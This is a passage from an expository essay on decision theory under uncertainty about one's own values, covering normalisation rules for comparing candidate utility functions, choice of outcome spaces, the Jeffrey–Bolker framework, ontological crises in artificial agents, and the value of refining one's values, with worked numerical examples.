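The symmetry disappears if the greengrocer also sells pickled herring, which is worth 0 to a carrot lover and −40 to an apple lover. No shopper has any reason to buy it, but it increases the range of the apple column from 10 to 50, while the range of the carrot column stays at 10. After range normalisation, carrots, the mixed bag and apples are worth 1, 0.6 and 0 in the carrot column, and 0.8, 0.92 and 1 in the apple column. Their averages are 0.9, 0.76 and 0.5, so the shopper should now buy carrots. The value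 of a perfect test falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

The other rules do no better. The table shows how much weight each rule gives to the apple column, relative to the carrot column, if we count the four options equally. Without the herring, the weight is always 1.

| Rule | What it makes equal | Weight of the apple column with herring on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Range | distance from worst to best | 0.20 |
| Max-mean | distance from the average to the best | 0.38 |
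| Mean-min | distance from the worst to the average | 0.12 |
| Variance | variance of the numbers | 0.21 |
| Deviation from the median | average distance from the median | 0.29 |
| Mean difference | average distance between two options | 0.23 |

The mixed bag is the best purchase only if the weight is between ⅔ and 1½, so the herring makes the shopper buy carrots under every rule. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one candidate dictate every choice will sometimes let an irrelevant option change the outcome, as the herring does here.

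MacAskill and colleagues would reply that we shouldn't set the scale separately for each menu. They distinguish narrow rules, which use only the present menu, from broad ones, which use all the options the agent might ever face. Narrow rules lead to cycles. Suppose there are three dishes and three equally probable rankings of them, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. When a menu has only two dishes, every rule in the table makes the difference between them the same size under each ranking, so the agent picks the dish that more rankings favour. It will pick dish 1 over dish 2, dish 2 over dish 3, and dish 3 over dish 1. Narrow rules also make it impossible for a decision to matter more on one theory than on another, although whether to tell a small lie, for example, may matter much more to a follower of Kant than to a utilitarian.

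A broad rule avoids both problems, but it requires a weight for every possible option. If the weights are the agent's current probabilities of facing each option, the scale shifts whenever the agent learns more about which options it will face. The agent may then pick one option knowing that it will soon wish it had picked another. This also undermines Good's theorem, because the agent expects to judge its later choices on a scale that it doesn't now accept. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the probabilities that the agent would have before any evidence. They admit that one can rarely tell where an option stands among all possible options, but say that they are offering a criterion of what is right, which need not be easy to apply.

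One way to choose between the rules is by a "principle of equal say", which holds that theories the agent finds equally probable should have equal influence on what it does. Max-mean and mean-min violate this principle because they treat mirror-image theories differently. One theory may rank a few options far below the rest, and another may rank the same options equally far above the rest. Neither theory seems to deserve more influence, but each of these rules gives one of them more.

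Their case against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her other 1 per cent is in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. On the second theory, lying is as bad as anything can be, so range normalisation makes it as bad as creating ten billion lives of agony would be on the first. Saving her family is worth only a tiny fraction of that range. Under range normalisation, Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth, even if she were only 0.000001 per cent confident in the theory that forbids lying.

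Two arguments lead MacAskill and colleagues to favour variance:

- A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a choice. We can treat the numbers a theory gives to n options as a point in n-dimensional space, and measure its influence by the distance to the nearest point where all the numbers are equal. For ordinary distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. Other ways to measure distance lead to range or to the average deviation from the median.
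- We can also ask how much difference a small increase in a theory's probability would make to the agent's choices. If we count only how often the choice changes, equal influence leads to the mean difference rule. If we also count how much each change matters on that theory, it leads to variance.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports on joint work with the same three philosophers and reaches a less confident verdict. The post calls range normalisation the "dumbest" rule but praises its formal properties. Of the rules discussed there, only range normalisation stays the same when we add an exact copy of an existing option. If the original greengrocer puts out a second, identical crate of apples, variance normalisation raises the weight of the apple column to about 1.04, which breaks the tie between apples and carrots in favour of apples.

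Armstrong worries more that irrelevant facts can change the weights. Suppose an agent's choices on sunny days matter most under one candidate, and its choices on cloudy days matter most under another. Neither candidate depends on the colour of the ink on the agent's letters, but the agent starts to notice the colour, only on sunny days. It now has more policies for sunny days, since it could do one thing after a letter in blue ink and another after one in black. Most of these policies mix good and bad choices, so their expected utilities lie closer together. The variance falls more for the first candidate than for the second, so the rule gives the first more weight.

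Range normalisation also doesn't work for theories on which things can get better or worse without limit. In Garrabrant's example, it can give almost any answer. If the agent could save at most one human and one chicken, the human counts for about three times as much as the chicken. If it could save one human and a thousand chickens, the human counts for a thousand times as much as each chicken. In the example with two elephants, the rule makes us indifferent between the two buttons. Tomasik adds that someone unsure whether to care only about themselves or about all animals would usually have to be selfish, because it is far easier to improve one life by a given fraction of its range than to improve all animals' lives by that fraction.

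The principle of equal say is open to doubt. It is hard to see how we could be unfair to a theory in the way we can be unfair to a person. If little is at stake according to a theory, we should presumably represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it may still be a reasonable policy for somebody who wants to keep one improbable theory from determining every choice, or who thinks there is no true comparison to find. A shopper who adopts it for such reasons is no longer calculating how good they expect their meal to be.

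### Comparing some values but not others

Some philosophers doubt that we can compare values across moral theories. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives the example of comparing the reasons total utilitarianism gives us to create new people with the reasons a view that counts only effects on particular people gives us to benefit someone who already exists. To maximise expected value across these theories, we have to be able to say which reasons are stronger. John Broome thinks such comparisons are almost never possible. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has a faction, and the factions bargain over how to divide the agent's resources. This works better for a donor, who can split money between causes, than for someone who must choose a single option.

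Harris defends a position between these extremes, that values are only sometimes comparable. Harris starts from the idea that each of us is like a crowd of different people living at different times, connected by continuous experience. Tastes seem to be among the easier things to compare. Someone who loved carrots as a child and loves apples now may remember enough to say that the two pleasures are about equally great, though probably not that one is 1.04 times the other.

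A rough comparison is often enough. Let k be the weight of the apple column relative to the carrot column, with both hypotheses still at probability ½. The mixed bag is the best purchase for any k between ⅔ and 1½, so a shopper who is confident that k is between 0.8 and 1.25 should buy it. A shopper who is confident only that k is between ¼ and 4 can't tell which purchase is best, but should still accept a free and perfect taste test, because it lets them buy the best food in each column whatever k is. An imperfect test is less safe. Scale and probability are interchangeable, so a range of scales acts like a vague probability, and we have seen that free information can harm an agent whose probabilities are vague.

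To decide how much to give up for a test, the shopper needs to know more about k. If k is between ⅔ and 1½, a perfect test is worth having as long as it takes less than 4 points off the meal in each column. If k is between ¼ and 4, the shopper can be sure it is worth having only if it takes off less than 2. Harris points out that without comparisons, the value of information may not be well defined. For example, if k could be any positive number, the shopper can't be sure that the test is worth any loss, however small, because buying apples untasted would be better if k were large enough.

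## Comparing utilities defined over different spaces

With a weight for the apple column, the shopper can compare two candidate utility functions over the same baskets of food. Other utility functions in the shopper's story are defined over different spaces. The mixture utility ū assigns numbers to baskets, U* to pairs of a basket and a taste, and V to states of belief. To compare these functions, we have to carry a utility function from one space to another, which is much easier in one direction than in the other.

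### From baskets to pairs and back

Every pair belongs to exactly one basket. For example, (carrots, θ_C) and (carrots, θ_A) both belong to carrots. The baskets therefore form a coarse space and the pairs a fine one. The other shopper is certain of valuing carrots, apples and the mixed bag at 5, 5 and 6. We can extend this utility function to the pairs by giving each pair the utility of its basket. We need no probabilities, because the extra detail makes no difference to this shopper.

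Going from pairs to baskets is harder. U* gives one carrot pair 10 and the other 0, so a single number for carrots has to be an average,

u(x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) · U*(x, θ),

where P(θ | x) is the probability of θ given basket x. If the basket carries no information about the shopper's taste, this is the mixture utility. The numbers now depend on what the shopper believes.

| Probability of liking carrots | Carrots | Apples | Mixed bag |
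|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

U* is the same in every row, but the best basket changes, so a new ranking of coarse outcomes doesn't show that the agent wants anything different.

Averaging also loses information. If we average U* into basket utilities at p = 0.5 and then assign each basket's utility to its pairs, both carrot pairs get 5 instead of 10 and 0. This is why we couldn't work out the value of a taste test from the mixture utility.

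Most of the outcomes people talk about are coarse in this sense. Savage's examples of outcomes include a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown. Suppose the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −90 with it. Then the swim is worth 9 if the chance of cramp is 1 per cent, and −10 if the chance is 20 per cent. The −90 is itself an average over drowning and not drowning. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might have utilities that don't depend on beliefs, but nobody chooses between complete worlds in practice.

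### Worlds, histories and strategies

The choice of space matters more when an agent is unsure of its utility function, because rules such as range normalisation give different results on different spaces. Suppose the shopper can buy carrots, which lead to one world, or a surprise box, which leads to any of a million other worlds with equal probability. A utility function over worlds assigns values to all million and one worlds, but the shopper's decision depends only on the value of the carrot world and the average value of the others.

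Suppose two candidate utility functions both assign 6 to the carrot world. One assigns 5 to every box world, while the other assigns 0 to half of them and 10 to the other half. Both give the box an expected utility of 5, so an agent certain of either would make the same choice. The range over worlds is 1 for the first candidate and 10 for the second. Range normalisation would therefore give the difference between carrots and the box ten times as much weight under the first candidate, because of differences among box worlds that could never affect what the agent does.

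We could avoid this by assigning utilities only to carrots and to the box as a whole, but that doesn't work when the agent makes several decisions in sequence. We can instead assign utilities to histories. A history is an alternating series of observations and actions that ends with the agent's last action, since the agent can influence nothing after that. We can turn any utility function over worlds into one over histories by averaging over the worlds in which each history could occur. Histories have to include actions because the meaning of an observation can depend on what the agent did. For example, a guest's praise for the dinner is good news about your cooking only if you cooked it.

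Most histories are extremely improbable, and a rule that counts them all equally lets them determine the scale. We could weight them by probability, but the probability of a history depends on what the agent does, which is what it is trying to decide. This suggests assigning utilities to strategies instead. These are the policies we met earlier, except that we count two of them as the same if they differ only in situations that neither would ever lead to. Once we fix a strategy σ, every history h has a probability, and

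U(σ) = Σ_h P(h | σ) · u(h).

This map from utilities over histories to utilities over strategies is linear, so adding two functions over histories adds the corresponding functions over strategies, and multiplying a function over histories by a constant multiplies the corresponding function over strategies by the same constant.

The map can send different utilities over histories to the same utilities over strategies. Suppose the greengrocer's is open with probability ½. If it is open, the shopper buys carrots or apples, and if it is closed, they go home. There are three histories but only two strategies. Let the histories "open, carrots", "open, apples" and "closed, home" have utilities 10, 0 and 0. The strategy of buying carrots is then worth 5 and the strategy of buying apples is worth 0. Utilities of 8, −2 and 2 give the same result. They make a closed shop better and an open one worse,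 which doesn't matter to the shopper but would matter to somebody who could decide whether the shop opens.

There can also be functions over strategies that the map does not produce. Suppose the open shop sells carrots, apples and the mixed bag, and a shopper who finds it closed can go home or to a café, which gives five histories and six strategies. The utility of a strategy is half the utility of what the shopper does if the shop is open plus half the utility of what they do if it is closed. Switching from apples to carrots must therefore change a strategy's utility by the same amount whether the shopper plans to go home or to the café if the shop is closed. A function that gives 1 to "carrots if open, café if closed" and 0 to the other five strategies violates this condition, so no utility function over histories can produce it.

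The missing functions are those that make the value of what happens depend on what would have happened otherwise. Allais's example seems to involve this dependence, since winning nothing may feel worse to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extended Jeffrey's decision theory to cover what could have happened, and showed that people with such preferences can still maximise desirability in the extended theory. They argue that the further conditions needed to recover standard expected utility imply very implausible principles about belief. If they are right, having a utility function that the map misses may not be irrational.

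For an agent that accepts expected utility over histories, strategies remove much of what is irrelevant. No strategy is redundant, because each is the unique best one for the utility function that gives 1 to every history it can produce and 0 to the rest. But we still have no neutral way to count strategies. We could treat them all alike, so that the scale stays the same if any two swap values, but in the café example such a swap can turn a function that some utilities over histories produce into one that none can. And as in the coloured ink example, a new and irrelevant observation can multiply the strategies for some days and not for others.

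### Propositions instead of outcomes

Jeffrey's theory avoids having to choose a basic space of outcomes. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, named after him and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied its axioms, everything is a proposition. "I buy carrots", "I like carrots" and "it will rain" are all propositions, and so are their combinations by "and", "or" and "not". Each proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability and a desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the rule that connects them as

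Des(p) = Σ_i P(p_i | p) · Des(p_i),

where the p_i are mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that together cover all the possibilities. We can divide up rain by whether we go to the beach or by the number of millimetres per hour, and its desirability comes out the same. This is the averaging rule that took us from pairs to baskets, now applied at every level. Bolker's axioms require that we can always divide a proposition further, so there is no bottom level at which averaging stops.

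Bolker derived both quantities from preferences between propositions. Besides completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition, he used two axioms:

- Averaging: if two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true lies between them in the agent's ranking. If they are equally good, it is as good as each of them.
- Impartiality: this axiom gives a test of whether two incompatible and equally good propositions, A and B, are equally probable. Take a better proposition C that is incompatible with both. If A is more probable than B, then C accounts for less of "A or C" than of "B or C", so "B or C" is better. The agent is indifferent exactly when A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same verdict for every C that isn't exactly as good as A and B.

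Broome concedes that we can explain the second axiom only by already assuming something like expected utility, but notes that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect.

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework removes a difficulty we had with U*, because it doesn't require preferences over impossible acts, as Savage's theorem does. In this framework, "carrots, for someone who likes them" is the proposition "I buy carrots and I like carrots", so the shopper doesn't have to imagine an act that produces this outcome in a state where they don't like carrots. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as one of the framework's two main advantages, because a theory shouldn't force an agent to rank things the agent considers impossible. The other advantage is that the agent can have beliefs about its own acts and future beliefs, since these are also propositions. For example, if the shopper trusts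 their future judgement and will then buy the best basket, the desirability of "I will be 80 per cent sure that I like carrots" is V(0.8) = 8.

The cost is that preferences now tell us less about the numbers. Preferences between propositions determine desirability only up to a transformation of the form

U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

and the probabilities change along with it. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal and cares only whether the editors accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. With numbers from another of their examples, her preferences fit either of these descriptions:

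| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in description 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility in description 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability in description 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Utility in description 2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

The proposition that the editors either accept or reject the paper has a desirability of ½ in description 1 and ½ ÷ ⅔ = ¾ in description 2. In both descriptions, this equals the desirability of revision. Samet and Schmeidler proved that such a trade-off is always possible, in which an agent that is more optimistic about the good outcomes also gains relatively less from moving up to them.

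Here we can exchange probability for scale within a single utility function, whereas in the shopper's table we could do so between two candidates. Acceptance beats revision by as much as revision beats rejection in description 1, but by only a third as much in description 2. Eve's preferences between propositions aren't enough to determine which description is right. If we also know her probabilities, her utilities are again fixed up to a choice of zero and unit. Broome explains that the ambiguity also disappears if her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

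### Which framework is more general

A utility function over worlds and a probability function together determine a proposition's desirability, which is the expected utility of the worlds in which it is true. The reverse is less obvious, since the Jeffrey–Bolker framework starts without worlds. Samet and Schmeidler sketch how to supply them. A theorem of Marshall Stone lets us represent the propositions as sets of states. We then take the total utility that each proposition contributes, which is its desirability times its probability, and differentiate it with respect to probability. This gives a utility for each state, roughly the limit of the desirabilities of smaller and smaller propositions that contain it. Technicalities aside, the two frameworks can represent the same preferences.

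Utilities over complete series of days and desirabilities of propositions can still differ in what an agent must compute. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button on at least one day in an endless series of days. A utility function over complete series gives 1 if anyone ever presses it and 0 otherwise. No procedure can calculate this value for every series by inspecting one day after another, because as long as nobody has pressed the button, somebody still might. But the desirability of "nobody has pressed it in the first hundred days" is the probability that somebody will press it later, which an agent may well be able to calculate.

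This advantage is not guaranteed. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of any finite series of days. But the probability that anyone ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, a number no program can compute. We could also use an outcome space with only two members, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". The utility function is then trivial, and the only difficulty is in the probabilities. The example therefore counts against using complete series as outcomes, not against utility functions in general.

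Samet and Schmeidler also show how preferences between events can reveal a suitable outcome space. They call an event complete if no further information would make it better or worse. An outcome is a complete event that we can't enlarge without making it incomplete. "Alice handles the paper" is not complete for Eve, because she would like it better if she also knew that Alice had accepted the paper. "The editors accept the paper" is complete, because it no longer matters to her who handled it.

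For the shopper, "I get carrots" is not complete, because adding "and I like carrots" raises its desirability from 5 to 10. "I get carrots and I like carrots" is complete, but we can enlarge it by adding "or I get apples and I like apples", which is equally good. The shopper has three outcomes: the food they like (utility 10), the food they dislike (0) and the mixed bag (6). This space is coarser than the six pairs, but its utilities don't depend on the shopper's beliefs, because utilities depend on beliefs only when an outcome merges things of unequal utility.

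### Outcomes that come from the agent's choices

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, go further and start with an agent's ranking of simple programs, rather than with states or outcomes. The programs have the form "if t, then a, else b", where t is a statement the agent could test and a and b are things it could do. An example is "if the label says sweet, buy apples, else buy carrots".

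Their central axiom is called cancellation. Suppose that, for every combination of test results, the programs in two lists prescribe the same actions the same number of times. If the agent likes each program in one list at least as much as its counterpart in the other, it must not like any of them more than its counterpart. An agent whose ranking is complete and satisfies this axiom ranks programs by expected utility for some choice of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. The states can be the possible combinations of test results.

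These numbers can be far from unique. Suppose the shopper ranks four programs from best to worst: carrots, "carrots if t, else apples", "apples if t, else carrots", and apples. This ranking fits any probability of t above ½ and any utilities that are higher for carrots than for apples. But suppose the agent also ranks lotteries between programs, and its ranking is complete and continuous. Blume and colleagues proved that its expected utilities are then unique up to a positive affine transformation, even if two descriptions of the agent use different states and outcomes.

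One economist might treat baskets of goods as the outcomes of a shopper's purchases, and another might use pairs of basket and taste. If their utility functions represent the same complete ranking of programs and lotteries, the expected utilities they assign to programs differ at most in their zero point and unit. We can therefore compare the two functions even though they have no outcomes in common.

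Expected utility still has content despite the theorem, but we now have to justify our choice of outcome space. Blume and colleagues point out that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only if we have some independent reason to accept that space. Otherwise, we can absorb any dependence of utility on the state by redescribing the outcomes, as we did when we moved θ into the outcome.

The framework also allows for an agent with unsettled preferences, such as a shopper who cannot yet rank carrots and apples. A state then needs to specify both the test results and one complete ranking that agrees with every preference the agent has settled so far. In this extended space, the complete ranking takes the place that θ had in U*. When the shopper decides that carrots are at least as good as apples, they rule out the states whose rankings disagree. Formally, this is conditionalisation, the same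 operation as learning that it is raining. In general, though, such a shopper has a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The theorem treats learning one's preferences like learning a fact, but it does not give the prior probability of each ranking.

Two descriptions of the same facts can also lead to two spaces. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. 18 per cent preferred radiation when the figures gave the number of patients who survived, and 44 per cent did when the same figures were given as the number who died. In the theory, "90 out of 100 live through surgery" and "10 out of 100 die" are different tests, and an agent may respond to them differently until it accepts that they are equivalent. The axioms then require the same choice under both descriptions.

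### A new model of the world

Sometimes an agent discovers that the space on which it defined its utilities doesn't describe the world correctly. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

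If the new model had only divided the old states into finer ones, each new state would belong to one old state and would inherit that state's utility. This fails when some new states don't belong to any old state. One could avoid the problem by assigning utilities only to the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we usually care about the world, and observations are only a proxy for it.

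He proposes a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. To do this, we translate a state into the other model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the prediction back. The best maps minimise the total relative entropy between these translated predictions and the original model's own, for both the next state and what the agent will observe.

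He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several locally optimal maps, and the table shows the best one from ten runs. The last row applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

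| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if only the right end matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if each old step to the right adds 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The result for the agent's actual goal is what most people would expect. The last row is less clear because the old utilities fit more than one goal. The agent should value the new squares at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 if it cares how many steps it is from the left end, but at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 if it cares how far along the corridor it is as a proportion of the corridor's length. The map produces neither set of values.

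The probabilities in φ are also not beliefs. The agent doesn't think that the middle square is old square 2 or old square 3, since it now knows that the old squares never existed. It can still average over them, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't justify doing so. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. The method works only when the two models have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large models.

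### The rate between information and outcomes

An agent can weigh information against other goods when the values of both are on the same scale. V is the highest expected value of U* that the shopper can reach, so it has the same zero and unit as U*. If we multiply U* by 4 and add 1, the same happens to V. A perfect test is worth 4, which is the difference between the mixed bag and the food the shopper likes. The 80 per cent test is worth 2, as much as a one-in-five chance of getting the right food instead of the wrong one. These equivalences hold whatever unit we choose.

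When the mixed bag sells out, the value of the perfect test rises to 5, half the difference between the right food and the wrong one. That value is still measured in the same unit as the food's. Bits can't be converted into food at a fixed rate, as we saw with the bonus for information gain.

A separate taste for information has no rate of this kind at first. Suppose the shopper's utility is u_θ(x) + λ · g(b), where g(p) = 20p(1 − p) is the taste for suspense and λ is its weight. The shopper's ranking of lotteries over food fixes u_θ up to the choice of zero and unit, and their ranking of lotteries over beliefs does the same for g, but neither ranking determines λ. To find it, we have to ask the shopper to compare pairs, each made up of an outcome and a belief. If they are indifferent between the mixed bag with no idea of their taste and the right food with full knowledge of it, then 6 +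 5λ = 10, and λ is 0.8. A free perfect test is then worth 4 − 5 × 0.8 = 0, so we could also have found λ by offering the test, because accepting or refusing it is a choice between lotteries over such pairs.

There may be no single rate to find. Compare these two coin tosses:

- the right food with full knowledge, or the mixed bag with no idea;
- the right food with no idea, or the mixed bag with full knowledge.

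If utility is a sum of one term for food and one for belief, the tosses are equally good, because both give the same chances of each food and of each belief. A shopper who enjoys suspense only over good food would prefer the second toss. They can still have a utility function over pairs, but the value they place on a belief depends on what they are eating.

The same approach works for utility functions over unrelated spaces. Suppose one function covers the shopper's food and another covers weekends away, with 0 for a wet weekend and 1 for a dry one. We can't tell from these functions whether a dry weekend is better than the mixed bag. We need preferences over a common space that includes both food and weekends. If the shopper finds a wet weekend as good as a 20 per cent chance of the right food, with the wrong food otherwise, and a dry weekend as good as a 70 per cent chance, the weekends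 have utilities of 2 and 7 on the food scale. A dry weekend is then better than the mixed bag, but a weekend halfway between wet and dry, at 4.5, is not.

We needed two answers because the shopper was choosing between food and a weekend, so both the zero and the unit mattered. If the shopper instead always gets one of each and the utilities add, the zeros cancel and only the ratio of the units matters. Either way, the shopper has to supply the comparison. We can always write down a common space, and a normalisation rule would give us numbers, but they would represent the shopper's preferences only if the shopper agreed with them.

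## Values that have not yet been worked out

To build the pairs (x, θ), we need a complete list of the hypotheses θ, which an agent that has not thought its values through may be unable to give. Suppose the shopper has never considered that they might like apples, so they put all their probability on θ_C and buy carrots. A friend who gives each hypothesis a probability of ½ calculates an expected utility of only 5 for the carrots and 6 for the mixed bag, which the shopper would buy if they considered both hypotheses.

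In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) calls this kind of difference the value of awareness. Here it is 1, and a perfect taste test would then add 4. Quiggin proved that the sum of the two values stays the same when the set of options changes, as long as the set is convex and the best result in each column doesn't change. If the mixed bag were worth 8 to everyone, awareness would be worth 3 and the test 2, which again adds up to 5.

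The friend can do this calculation but the shopper can't, because it uses a hypothesis the shopper has never considered. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that unawareness can also give ordinary information a negative value, even for an agent with correct probabilities for everything it is aware of. This can happen because the agent may misread what its own changing awareness reveals.

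Many people are better placed than this shopper because they suspect that their values need more thought and have some idea how much difference it might make.

### Splitting an act into finer ones

London and Mohseni (2025) model an agent that has not yet worked out its values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Their example is an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. At first, each sees only two options: divide the orange, or fight for all of it and risk getting nothing. Then they think or talk about what they want it for. The arborist wants to plant the seeds, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. "Divide the orange" turns out to include several options, and giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind is better for both than a division that ignores what each wants.

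The model uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts are propositions that we can divide into more specific ones. A coarse act A splits into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are two ways of doing A that the agent had not distinguished before. We can keep splitting to get as many versions of A as we like. The agent can even discover a new act this way, if its original acts include "something I haven't thought of" and we split that.

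Before reflecting, the agent doesn't know what B₁ and B₂ will be, but it has probabilities for how reflection will turn out. Each possible result gives the utilities u₁ and u₂ of the two finer acts, and the probability q that an agent doing A would do it in the first way. London and Mohseni require that

U₀(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂],

where U₀(A) is A's present utility and E is the average over the possible results. In other words, an act's present value equals its expected value after reflection. An agent that expected to think better of A later should think better of it now. This is a counterpart, for values, of the rule that an agent's later probabilities average out to its present ones.

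### Why reflection pays

The main theorem is that splitting a best act into two finer acts before choosing raises expected utility if the agent thinks the two may differ in value. The proof has four steps.

1. By the reflection principle, the present utility of the best act A is the expected value of q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂.
2. After reflecting, the agent can choose either finer act, so it can get at least the higher of u₁ and u₂.
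3. The higher of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them. If both weights are positive, it is strictly above the average unless the numbers are equal.
4. The agent gives a positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being unequal, so the expected value of the higher one is greater than A's present utility.

Suppose the arborist thinks reflection is equally likely to show that they care mainly about the seeds or that they want the orange intact. If they divide the orange without reflecting first, they are equally likely to get the seeds or the rind.

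| | Cares mainly about the seeds (probability 1/2) | Wants the orange intact (probability 1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide, take the seeds | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Divide, take the rind | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Divide without thinking | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Fight | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without reflection, the arborist should divide the orange, for an expected utility of 5. If they reflect first, they will take the seeds in the first case and fight in the second, for an expected utility of (10 + 4)/2 = 7, so reflection is worth 2.

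The gain is strict because u₁ and u₂ may differ. London and Mohseni call this assumption refinement uncertainty, but it can hold without any uncertainty. An arborist who was sure that one way of dividing was worth 10 and the other 4 would value dividing at 7, and would gain 3 by finding out which way was which.

The proof also needs q to be strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent must not be certain to choose the better version without reflection. Suppose an arborist who cares about the seeds would notice them while cutting, and take them nine times out of ten. Dividing without reflecting first is then worth (9.4 + 3)/2 = 6.2, and reflection adds only 0.8. The theorem therefore compares reflection with acting at some risk of choosing the worse version. Many people work out the details of a plan as they carry it out, so reflecting first may add little for them.

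If reflection costs more than it gains, the agent should skip it. At a cost of 2.5, the arborist would get 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 by reflecting, less than the 5 they get by dividing at once. London and Mohseni also consider a series of splits that each cost c and bring a smaller gain than the one before. The agent should continue until the next gain is less than c. With gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and a cost of 0.6, it should make two splits, for a net gain of 1.8. This rule relies on the gains shrinking. One distinction may be worth little until the agent has drawn another, just as the labels on the shopper's boxes were worth nothing without a taste test. In that case, an agent that stops at the first small gain will stop too soon.

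London and Mohseni extend the result to two parties. Suppose a player in a zero-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to 0, splits an act into two versions. The split changes both players' payoffs by amounts that average zero but may not be exactly opposed. The expected total payoff in the best equilibrium then rises above 0, because a version that both players like less drops out of play. The proof also assumes that the two versions are interchangeable beforehand and that the players' changes are not negatively correlated. This excludes games like chess, where the rules keep the payoffs opposed. In bargaining, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, a rule proposed by John Nash. If one party wants only the seeds of an orange and the other only the rind, splitting the orange doubles both payoffs. The theorem says that both parties generally gain on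 average, but its proof assumes that neither can lose when the set of possible agreements grows. That is false for Nash's rule, since new agreements can move the parties from 0.75 each to 1 and 0.7, which leaves one of them worse off. The conclusion still holds if the two parts of the good are equally valuable and nothing distinguishes the parties beforehand, because the product of their gains cannot fall, and so neither can the average.

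### Refining values and learning facts

London and Mohseni claim that refining one's values cannot be reduced to learning facts. That claim is doubtful because the arborist's table has the same structure as the shopper's. The arborist's table is a kind of extended space, and "reflect, then choose" is a policy in it.

We can also divide the gain of 2 into two parts, neither of which requires a new principle of rational choice. Suppose the arborist learned which column they were in but could still only fight or divide without thinking. They would get (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. This gain of 0.5 is an ordinary value of information, and Good's theorem covers it. The other 1.5 comes from having an extra option, since the arborist can now take the seeds on purpose.

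London and Mohseni describe rational choice as having two stages, "refine, then maximize". But an agent with probabilities over the results of reflection already maximises expected utility when it decides whether to refine, as the arborist does when reflection costs 2.5.

An agent can assign numbers to the possible results of reflection without being able to list its candidate utility functions. The arborist may think it likely that one way of dividing is worth 10 and another 4, without having any idea that the difference concerns seeds. Without descriptions of the outcomes, they cannot form the pairs (x, θ). They also cannot choose the first row of the table, because nobody can set out to take the seeds before thinking of them. We filled in the labels from outside, as the friend did for the shopper. The arborist can use their own space to decide whether to reflect, but not to decide what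 to do if they don't.

It is also harder to see where the probabilities come from. The shopper could ask how many people like apples, but the arborist can only recall how often further thought has changed their mind about such things. The next case may not resemble the earlier ones.

London and Mohseni support their claim mainly with games, where information can do harm but refinement still brings expected gains. However, refinement brings these gains only under the assumptions of their theorems. Suppose the baker can either let the arborist cut up the orange or go home, and going home leaves each of them with 1. As long as the arborist thinks only of "cutting it up", each expects 2 from that, so the baker stays. The arborist then sees two ways to cut it. One gives the baker 4 and the arborist 1, and the other gives the baker 0 and the arborist 3. With equal probabilities, these still average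 2 for each person, as the reflection principle requires. But if the baker knows that the arborist has seen the difference, the baker expects the arborist to choose the second way and goes home. Both end up with 1 instead of 2, so drawing a distinction has hurt them just as learning the state hurt the players in Osborne's game.

The claim is right about what the agent can describe in advance, but the difference in games is one of assumptions.

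### Choosing while values conflict

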